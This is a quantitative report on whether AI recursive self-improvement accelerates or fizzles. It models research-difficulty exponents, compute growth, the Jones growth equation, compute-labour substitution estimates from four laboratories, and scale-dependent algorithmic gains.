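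Tom Davidson, who models the speed of AI takeoff, classifies outcomes on fixed compute by the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the simplest model r is 1/k, so cubic difficulty means r = 1/3. In a passage quoted by commenters on *The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidson says the doublings come faster and faster when r is above 1. When r is below 1 there is a "software fizzle", in which progress continues but with "slower and slower doublings". He notes that software progress could still speed up if the physical computing power behind it grew increasingly quickly.

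### What a true plateau requires

A slowdown can look like a plateau for a very long time. If the first doubling takes a year and k is 4, the next three take 8, 64 and 512 years. Someone who lived through the first 73 years would see three doublings but would not live to see the fourth. The distinction matters mainly because more compute would shorten the 512 years, but it would not help if the next doubling were impossible.

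*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a way to work out whether a system will reach a given level of intelligence in finite time. The total time is the sum of the times for every small gain on the way, and each gain takes longer when the rate of improvement is lower. For smooth laws like Roth's, this sum is finite for every finite level as long as the rate stays above zero all the way up, which Ord calls the positivity condition. Roth's cubic system meets it because 1/(3I) is positive however large I becomes, and his logarithmic system meets it too.

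A system that never improved would still complete any finite amount of research if it ran for long enough, and a system that does improve will finish sooner. So if each level of intelligence takes a finite amount of research to reach, and completed work stays useful, the system will eventually reach every level. A true plateau requires either that the useful research adds up to a finite total however long the project runs, or that some finite level takes an infinite amount of research to reach.

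The first kind of failure includes Naam's model, in which no design benefits from more than one generation's work, and the versions where a fixed share of knowledge goes out of date. It would also include a project that loses its funding. Chalmers's example, in which gains halve from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, is of the second kind. If each generation works equally long, no finite number of generations reaches the level 21% above the start, so reaching it would take infinite effort.

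Benthall makes a more physical argument. He considers a machine that predicts by Bayesian updating, revising the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. The machine could improve its accuracy until its calculations are exact, and its speed until it reaches the limit of its hardware. Benthall takes recalcitrance to be infinite at both limits. He thinks the machine cannot sensibly revise its initial probabilities by itself. He finds no limit to the improvement possible from better data, but that data has to come from outside the machine.

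The hardware limit is the convincing one, and it applies well beyond prediction. A fixed set of chips has finite memory, so it can hold only finitely many different programs, one of which must be the best at AI research. Research ability on strictly fixed compute therefore has a ceiling, and a law like I^k can only be an approximation that holds below it. Benthall doesn't estimate where the ceiling lies, and Ord allows that growth might level off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point. Davidson's median guess is that accelerating software progress, if it happened at all, would last for two to three orders of magnitude before returns worsened. The ceiling would be higher still, because his guess is about when a slowdown begins.

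In principle, a project's past progress could show which situation it is in. Under a power law, each doubling of the total time the project has run eventually raises intelligence by the same percentage, 41% for k = 3 and 26% for k = 4. Under exponential difficulty, each doubling adds roughly the same number of points. Near a plateau, both the percentage gain and the point gain shrink towards zero. However, the test needs several doublings of elapsed time with compute held fixed, and no AI laboratory has ever held its compute fixed for long.

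### The objections from computational complexity

Naam's appeal to chemistry is one instance of a broader argument from computational complexity, the theory of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* lays it out, the argument is that most tasks that require intelligence become intractable as they grow, so even the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and therefore earns only slightly larger rewards and has only a small effect on the world. Branwen disputes nearly every step, and his objections bear on different conclusions.

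The most damaging objection to Naam's argument is that he holds resources fixed. Branwen reads the graph much as this report reconstructs it above, with a constant amount of computation yielding a smaller gain each time. The same relationship can be used to work out how much computation each doubling of intelligence requires. That amount rises steeply but is finite at every stage, and intelligence does not converge to a limit. Assuming fixed resources would make sense for an AI permanently confined to a single computer, but Branwen wonders how intelligent such an AI could be if it never found a way to get more.

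A single thousandfold increase in the effort available to each generation raises the ceiling in Naam's model from 2.83 to 89 for cubic difficulty and from 2.52 to 25 for k = 4. For exponential difficulty, the ceiling rises only from 3.15 to about 11 (arithmetic). Better engineering has the same effect. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as a thousandfold speedup from specialised chips, because they don't change the shape of the curve, but they can still determine how far along the curve one gets.

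Branwen also objects that a modest lead in intelligence can be worth a lot. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, against a peak of about 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. By Branwen's calculation, the program would win about 94% of single games against him but 99.8% of five-game matches, so an advantage grows when contests repeat. Similarly, extra neurons apparently bring diminishing returns, but that did not stop humans from taking over the planet. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat, yet intelligence does not seem to rise in proportion in either case. Branwen adds that Good and Vinge needed intelligence only to end up above the human level, not to grow without end.

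These are good reasons not to find a plateau reassuring. A system that stopped at 2.83 times the research ability of its makers could still transform the world, particularly if a million copies of it were running. But these reasons don't show that self-improvement would continue, and on that point much of Naam's case still holds. With compute fixed and k above 1, there is no runaway, whether or not research accumulates. The "blink of an eye" in the title of his second post would require either difficulty that rises more slowly than intelligence or new hardware arriving very quickly. Branwen calls greater use of resources "always an option for a powerful agent", but that is true only while more resources are available at a price the agent can pay.

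Naam's favourite real-world example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores worked on better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. He points out that this loop never led to runaway growth, and that the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time doesn't fit his graph either. Under a square law with fixed effort, the gains should have shrunk from 41% to 19% to 9% and then to almost nothing, and for decades they didn't. The industry's effort was growing because, as a commenter on Roth's post observed, investment in semiconductor research grew exponentially too.

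## How fast compute must grow to keep progress going

Roth's model can include growing compute if the rate of research is compute multiplied by intelligence, instead of intelligence alone. If compute then grows exponentially, intelligence does too, but at a slower rate when difficulty rises more steeply.

### The growth rule

Let R be all the research done so far, C the compute in use and I the intelligence of the current system. The model has two parts:

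dR/dt = C × I

R = I^k

When intelligence rises by a small amount, the total research it requires rises by k·I^(k−1) times that amount. The research arriving at rate C × I has to cover this, so

k·I^(k−1) × dI/dt = C × I.

Dividing both sides by I leaves k·I^(k−2) × dI/dt = C, with intelligence only on the left and compute only on the right. For any k above 1, the left side is k/(k−1) times the rate at which I^(k−1) grows. Adding up both sides over time gives

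I^(k−1) = its starting value + ((k−1)/k) × all compute used since the start.

Compute used means computing power multiplied by time, measured in units such as chip-years. In this model, a laboratory that runs 1,000 chips for ten years reaches the same level as one that runs 10,000 chips for one year.

Now suppose that compute grows exponentially at a continuous rate g. The total used soon grows at the same rate, because recent years account for most of it. I^(k−1) therefore grows at rate g, and intelligence itself grows at rate

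g/(k−1).

If compute grows fivefold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, and intelligence grows by a factor of 5^(1/(k−1)) each year. The table shows this factor, calculated for several exponents.

| k | Growth of intelligence per year | Time per doubling | Increase in compute per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 times | 5.2 months | 2 times |
| 3 | 2.24 times | 10.3 months | 4 times |
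| 4 | 1.71 times | 15.5 months | 8 times |
| 5 | 1.50 times | 20.7 months | 16 times |
| 10 | 1.20 times | 3.9 years | 512 times |

No finite exponent k makes intelligence plateau as long as compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Even with k = 100, intelligence would grow by about 1.6% a year. But growth slows as k rises, and each increase in k slows it most when k is low. Going from k = 2 to k = 3 cuts annual growth in intelligence from 400% to 124%, while going from k = 4 to k = 5 cuts it from 71% to 50%.

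Intelligence approaches these rates from any starting point. Its growth rate in the equation is C/(k·I^(k−1)), so a system that is weak for the compute available improves quickly, while one that is strong for it improves slowly until compute catches up. In the fourth-power case, if the first doubling would take a year on fixed compute, the next three would take 8, 64 and 512 years. If compute instead grows fivefold a year from the start, the four doublings take 0.60, 1.11, 1.26 and 1.29 years (calculated from the equation).

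A single large purchase of chips has a much smaller effect. If a project with k = 4 doubles its compute once and then returns to fivefold annual growth, its systems end up 26% more intelligent than they would have been. This puts the project about five months ahead but leaves its growth rate unchanged (arithmetic). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues, using a different model, that more compute, money or researchers can speed up progress without changing whether the improvement loop can sustain itself.

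### The compute bill for each doubling

In the fourth-power example, each doubling needed eight times as much compute as the one before it to avoid taking longer. In general the factor is 2^(k−1), which gives the last column of the table above.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model that measures progress in research papers. Each AI system writes one paper a month, and the hardware can run one system at first. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same hardware can then run two systems. In the "fizzle" example, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so with fixed hardware the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months.

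Hardware must grow much faster if difficulty rises with the fourth power, because the first three doublings would then take 2, 32 and 512 papers. After the first doubling, the original hardware could run two systems, which would need 16 months to write the next 32 papers. With eight times the hardware, 16 systems could write them in two months. The third doubling would also take two months if the hardware grew another eightfold, to 64 times the original. Efficiency would have risen fourfold by then, so 256 systems could run at once.

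The compute needed multiplies with each doubling of intelligence. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take about a million times the compute for k = 3, a billion times for k = 4 and a trillion times for k = 5. If compute grew fivefold a year, reaching those amounts would take 8.6, 12.9 and 17.2 years. That is a long time for any physical industry to keep growing so fast, so the practical limit is probably how long the growth can last.

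Under this rule, for intelligence to double every year, compute must grow fourfold a year if k = 3 and eightfold if k = 4. Fivefold growth a year is enough to keep that pace for k up to about 3.3.

### Slower compute growth and steeper difficulty

Compute might instead grow as a power of time. For example, it might grow linearly if factories made the same number of chips every year and nobody retired old ones. The table shows how intelligence eventually grows in each case, where t is time and compute in the middle column grows as t^m (arithmetic).

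| Total difficulty | Constant compute | Compute grows as t^m | Compute grows exponentially at rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| I^k, k below 1 | Infinite in finite time | Infinite in finite time | Infinite in finite time |
| I^k, k = 1 | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Exponential of an exponential |
| I^k, k above 1 | As t^(1/(k−1)) | As t^((m+1)/(k−1)) | Exponential, at rate g/(k−1) |
| e^I | As the logarithm of t | As the logarithm of t, m+1 times as fast | Linear, about g points a year |

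With k = 4, intelligence grows as the two-thirds power of time if compute grows linearly, and linearly if compute grows as the square of time. Neither case has a ceiling. For k above 1, intelligence can level off in this model only if the total compute ever used is finite, which would require compute to shrink.

When difficulty is exponential, each further point of intelligence multiplies the total research needed by the same factor. Exponential growth multiplies compute by a constant factor every year, so intelligence rises by a roughly constant number of points a year. If the factor per point is e, about 2.72, fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 1.6 points a year. Rising intelligence speeds this up only slightly, because going from 50 to 51 makes research just 2% faster, while the next point still takes 2.72 times as much total research. To double intelligence at regular intervals,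 a project would have to roughly square its compute with every doubling.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same range of outcomes in terms of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Progress is slow if linear gains in capability require exponentially more effective compute, and exponential if capability rises in proportion to it. The actual outcome may be anywhere between the two, but even linear progress is far better than what fixed compute allows. The next table assumes that a system of intelligence 1 takes a year to do one unit of research on the starting compute (arithmetic).

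| Total difficulty | From 1 to 10, fixed compute | From 1 to 10, compute fivefold a year | From 1 to 100, fixed compute | From 1 to 100, compute fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 149 years | 3.4 years | 15,000 years | 6.3 years |
| k = 4 | 1,332 years | 4.8 years | 1.3 million years | 9.1 years |
| e^I | 2,490 years | 5.2 years | 2.7 × 10^41 years | 60 years |

These are the same difficulty laws under which progress looked hopeless with fixed compute. In the exponential case, the last column assumes that compute keeps growing fivefold a year for 60 years, which would multiply it by about 10^42 (arithmetic). No one could build that many chips, so the compute needed would exceed any realistic expansion well before level 100. The fourth-power case takes about nine years of growth and a two-millionfold increase in compute, which is still enormous but much less implausible.

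### The economists' equation

The Jones model gives a similar rule, with population in place of compute. Jones (1995) proposed the model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* because many growth models of the time implied that a larger research effort would make the economy grow permanently faster, and data from industrialised economies contradicted this.

The central equation, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* presents it, is

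dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is. As before, λ stands for duplication among researchers and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. When technology doubles, its percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β if the number of researchers stays the same.

For technology to grow at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this formula for the whole economy. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) gives the same result in words, writing that long-run growth is the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort.

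The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. In the simpler model R = I^k, so intelligence grows at 1/k times the growth rate of research. The two match when

k = β/λ, and r = 1/k = λ/β.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows the connection by integrating the economists' equation over time. A^β then grows in proportion to the total research done so far, adjusted for duplication. If there is no duplication, λ is 1 and this is the law R = I^k, with β in place of k.

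When AI systems do the research, the workforce L is compute multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses it. If compute grows at rate g and A grows at rate a, the workforce grows at rate g + a. Steady growth requires a = (g + a)/k, so a = g/(k−1), the same rule as before. In the fourth-power example, compute grows fivefold a year and intelligence 1.71-fold, so research effort grows 8.55-fold. Since 8.55 is 1.71 to the fourth power, research effort doubles four times for every doubling of intelligence.

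This also gives researchers a way to measure r, the return to research, without estimating λ and β separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The ratio β/λ determines the steady growth rate and the compute required, but how progress slows on fixed compute also depends on duplication. For example, λ = 0.5 with β = 1.5 and λ = 1 with β = 3 both give k = 3. On fixed compute, intelligence grows linearly in the first case, which includes duplication, but only as the square root of time in the second, which has none (own calculation). The workforce expands slowly when compute is fixed, so the waste from duplication grows slowly too. If part of the apparent difficulty of AI research is really duplication, a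 shortage of compute would slow progress less than the simple model implies.

The notation in this literature is easy to confuse. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β in his growth equation, not for the returns to research. For cubic difficulty without duplication, his r is −1 and the returns to research are 1/3, though both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate on fixed compute. Ord also uses k for an ordinary constant. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes φ where Ord writes 1 − β, and notes that other researchers express the condition for an explosion as λ/(1−φ) above 1, where the fraction is the returns to research.

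*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which works out to a k of 3.2 and an r of about 0.31. On those figures, the difficulty of ordinary technological progress rises slightly more steeply than a cubic. Progress has continued because the research workforce kept growing, by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015 according to an estimate the paper cites. This is the best historical precedent for a growing input making up for steeply rising difficulty, but it concerns the productivity of whole economies, so it is weak evidence about k in AI research.

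### When the loop can do without more compute

Suppose a project has 1% more compute than it otherwise would. Its research effort is then 1% higher, which eventually raises intelligence by r%. More intelligent systems do more research, so effort rises by a further r%, which raises intelligence by another r² percent, and so on. The total gain is r + r² + r³ + … percent. For k = 4, r is 0.25, and the gains of 0.25%, 0.06%, 0.02% and so on add up to 0.33%. In general, r is 1/k and the sum is 1/(k−1), which is why that fraction appears in the growth rule (arithmetic).

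The sum is finite only if r is below 1. If r is above 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one, and the process accelerates without further compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies Davidson's threshold of r = 1 to fully automated research. Its conclusion that progress fades when r is below 1 assumes that compute doesn't grow fast enough to compensate.

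In Forethought's example of the accelerating case, each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and according to the equation, infinitely many of them fit into eight months. More hardware would bring that endpoint forward, but the doublings would speed up without it. Ord points out that the equation would stop being accurate before then.

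When r is below 1 and growth is steady, r is the share of growth in research effort that comes from rising intelligence, and compute supplies the rest. The two therefore contribute equally when k = 2, while compute supplies three quarters of the growth when k = 4. Whenever r is below one third, the faster-than-cubic case, compute supplies more than two thirds.

When difficulty is steep, recursive self-improvement mostly amplifies the growth of compute, and by a modest amount. If the research rate depended on compute alone, with no help from better AI, intelligence would grow at rate g/k. With k = 4 and compute growing fivefold a year, intelligence would grow by a factor of 1.50 a year, and self-improvement raises that only to 1.71. With k = 2, where difficulty is less steep, self-improvement raises the factor from 2.24 to 5 (arithmetic). If compute stops growing, exponential progress stops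 too, even if the systems go on improving.

The loop could also sustain itself by earning the money for its own chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to their model and assume that compute builds up in proportion to economic output. If output rises as intelligence to the power e, and we leave aside training compute and data and assume no duplication, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration works out to e > k − 1. For k = 4, a doubling of intelligence would have to raise output more than eightfold. That is a demanding requirement, so when difficulty rises steeply, compute growth probably has to come at least partly from outside the loop.

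### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that compute and intelligence multiply each other, so more of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. That fails if, for instance, better researchers cannot make up for a lack of experiments. The rule also assumes that research gets a roughly constant share of compute. If training runs or paying customers take a growing share, g must be the growth rate of the compute left for research.

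The second assumption is that k stays constant. Forethought defends this partly by analogy with experience curves, which show that costs in many industries fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. For transistors and solar panels, the pattern has held for decades and across several orders of magnitude. However, these curves describe production, not research, and Eth and Davidson admit that most of their evidence for a constant r is speculative or indirect. They also expect r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit of what AI can do on a given amount of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give a small-scale example of such a limit, noting that if the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, it can improve at most twofold.

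If k rises gradually while compute keeps growing at the same rate, progress slows. Annual doublings that took fourfold growth in compute at k = 3 would take sixteenfold growth at k = 5. At the physical limit, research per chip would stop improving. Adding chips would still increase the total amount of research, but would no longer make the systems better at it.

The third assumption, that research accumulates, matters much less when compute grows than when it is fixed. In Naam's model, each generation starts its research from nothing, and with k = 4 and fixed compute, intelligence never passes 2.52. If compute instead grows fivefold per generation, successive generations reach 2, 3.56, 6.14, 10.5 and 18, and growth settles at the same 1.71-fold per generation found earlier (arithmetic). Intelligence then has no ceiling, even though each generation still discards all earlier research. Research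 effort grows 8.55-fold per generation, so the latest generation does 88% of all the research ever done, and losing the rest makes little difference.

That calculation also shows that the rule holds when improvement comes in separate generations of fixed length. The generation time needs to shrink towards zero only if growth is to become infinite in finite time.

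## What compute can and cannot replace in AI research

The growth rule assumes that better AI systems can always make up for a shortage of compute. They can do the thinking in AI research, which economists call cognitive labour, but an experiment needs a certain amount of calculation no matter how clever its designer is.

### Elasticity of substitution

Suppose a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish. With ten times the labour, the thinking takes a tenth as long and the project takes 55% of its original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. With unlimited labour, the thinking takes no time and research goes twice as fast, and only more compute can speed it up further.

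The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the price of compute halves relative to that of researchers, a laboratory with σ = 1 uses twice as much compute per researcher and splits its budget as before. With σ = 2, it uses four times as much, and compute's share of the budget rises. With σ = 0.5, as in the half-and-half project, it uses 1.4 times as much, and compute's share falls. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

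The usual formula for the speed of research Y, with compute K and labour L given equal weight, is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y cannot exceed K × 2^(−1/ρ). The table shows the calculated speed-up in research when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
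|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | No limit |

The rows from −0.4 to 0 are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but they differ by a factor of almost 200 with a million times the labour. An estimate from ordinary conditions is therefore a poor guide to a world with vast numbers of AI researchers.

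### Davidson's ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies this formula to AI research. At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by at most a factor of 32 if compute stayed fixed. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an elasticity of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, which gives a limit of about six. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits from about 2 to 100.

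Davidson thinks these estimates overstate the bottleneck. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also mostly cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. He cites Charles Jones's suggestion that firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

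The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Smarter researchers could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. They might also find improvements that need few experiments, and Davidson argues that only one such route has to work.

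Davidson judges a limit below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after thinking through these possibilities and talking to AI researchers. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but might well slow the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year. The criticisms of the manufacturing estimates are convincing, but they mainly show that nobody knows ρ. The case for a value near zero depends on informed guesses, and Davidson says a sceptic could reasonably defend a low limit.

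A small test suggests that AI labour can stop helping before experiments run short. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human contributors kept producing gains for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and more capable agents might get further.

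### The ceiling rises with compute

Davidson's limit applies to fixed compute. In the formula, doubling compute doubles the maximum speed of research, so if compute grows fivefold a year, the maximum speed does too. When σ is below 1, research speed eventually grows only as fast as compute, because the extra labour from smarter systems no longer helps. Intelligence then grows at g/k, the rate found earlier for research that gets no help from better AI.

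The table shows long-run growth in intelligence per year when compute grows fivefold and adding researchers causes no duplication (arithmetic).

| How compute and AI labour combine | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | 5.00 times | 1.71 times |
| In between (σ = 1, equal weights) | 2.92 times | 1.58 times |
| Complements (σ below 1) | 2.24 times | 1.50 times |

At k = 4, complementarity lengthens each doubling of intelligence by a third, from 15.5 months to 20.7, while at k = 2 it makes each doubling take twice as long. People who expect difficulty to grow faster than cubically therefore have less reason to worry about this bottleneck than people who expect it to grow mildly.

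The loss disappears if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson points out that when AI algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given capability. If the number of experiments rises in proportion to intelligence, as AI labour does, both inputs grow at the same rate and the simple growth rule holds for any elasticity (arithmetic). This holds only if experiments on systems of a given capability stay useful while the best systems keep improving.

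### Estimates from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, although the years they list for the four firms add up to 25. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rose for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, after allowing for permanent differences between the firms.

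With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes (standard error 0.34, or 0.66 allowing for uncertainty in the data). Larger models may require larger experiments, so a second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. This is research compute divided by the compute used for training, multiplied by a constant for how well results from smaller experiments carry over. The elasticity falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18, or 0.42 with data uncertainty). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

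The two results differ because raw compute became cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on both. That is what they would do if raw compute could replace labour but labour could not replace near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also work out when algorithms would improve explosively on fixed compute. They write φ for the exponent 1 − β in the economists' equation and λ for duplication. If the elasticity σ is above 1, explosive improvement requires φ + λ > 1, which means k must be below 1. If σ is exactly 1, it requires φ + wλ > 1, where w is labour's weight in the formula, so with equal weights k must be below one half. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill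 and Wu consider fairly implausible. Faster-than-cubic difficulty meets none of the three conditions (arithmetic), so at that steepness σ affects only how much a laboratory gains from growing compute.

The data are weak, as Whitfill and Wu admit. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and they had to guess which chips each firm used. They also treat all researchers as equally skilled. Research compute is their coarsest figure. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every firm in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. That would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to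 one, 27 times the assumed figure, though the two sources may classify the same work differently.

A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could then be badly wrong. Because research compute is assumed to be always a third of training compute, training compute also appears on both sides of the near-frontier regression. The estimate then depends only on whether headcount fell when wages rose relative to compute prices, with training compute held constant (own derivation). Headcount didn't fall, which is weak evidence that a laboratory cannot replace experiments with labour.

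The estimate for raw compute also varies with the data and price calculations used. It stays above 2 when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind's data, but it drops to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020. With a different calculation of compute prices, it drops to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. They call that result qualitatively similar, but it changes the answer to the question they set out to settle, because inputs are substitutes above 1 and complements below it. The near-frontier estimate stays near or below zero in all these checks.

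Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data also end before AI systems did much research. Since then, OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems grew 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been at most 1% at the start. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues describe the most direct one, which would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

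### If experiments must be near frontier size

If the near-frontier estimate is right, a laboratory can run more useful experiments only if its research compute grows faster than its training runs. If both grow fivefold a year, the laboratory can run the same number of near-frontier experiments next year as this year. If σ is also below 1, research speed stays under a fixed ceiling, no matter how many chips the laboratory buys or how intelligent its systems become.

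With k = 4, research then accumulates at a steady rate and intelligence grows as the fourth root of time, so each doubling of intelligence takes 16 times as long as the last (arithmetic). In the simple model, the factor is only 8 even with fixed compute, because smarter systems still speed up research. Here they don't, and the additional compute goes into making each experiment larger. Progress slows severely but has no upper limit. Better algorithms don't help either, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models in the same proportion.

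The laboratory could stop enlarging its training runs and spend all its new compute on experiments. The number of experiments would then grow fivefold a year, and intelligence would grow by about 50% a year. If training runs instead grew threefold a year while research compute grew fivefold, intelligence would grow by about 14% a year (our calculation). But a laboratory that stops enlarging its training runs gives up the gains that larger models bring, and its competitors may keep enlarging theirs.

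Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. Testing ideas at a thousandth of frontier size would allow a thousand times as many experiments as testing at full size, but the number wouldn't grow over time, because the experiments would have to grow as fast as frontier models. To escape this bottleneck, researchers would have to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of frontier size. If experiments of a constant size stayed informative, all new research compute would go into running more of them.

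By one comparison, the number of near-frontier experiments that all the world's AI chips could run is already falling by about a third every year. This figure is calculated from two growth rates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

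Davidson argues against the bottleneck. For ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a good objection to a strict version of the bottleneck, but it assumes that the measured algorithmic progress came from experiments, and much of it may have come from the growth in training runs.

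### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Some discoveries save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs. A laboratory that makes such a discovery benefits more from it each time it expands its training runs, even if it discovers nothing else. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from growth in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for this while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models on web text, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes brought less than a twofold gain. Together, the tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their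 separate gains.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run because the transformer has a lower difficulty exponent. In the experiments, that advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, it reaches 352-fold. The Chinchilla study's finding that developers should enlarge their training data as fast as their models also brings gains that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it added a further 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Including smaller changes, they account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla finding make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

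The same models can therefore show fast progress or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with the same improved design, trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Someone who used LSTMs as the baseline would report steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had discovered anything since the series began.

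If this explains much of the historical record, Davidson's reply is weaker, because measured progress could have continued while useful experiments became scarcer. Small experiments would also miss some of the best ideas, since ideas that help only at large scale look unimpressive in small tests.

These figures are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute, though. If the measured difference between the two scaling exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the results at 10^16 operations held fixed. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better than the ones tested. The experiments left out improvements in training data, and the study ends in 2023, so it doesn't cover the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

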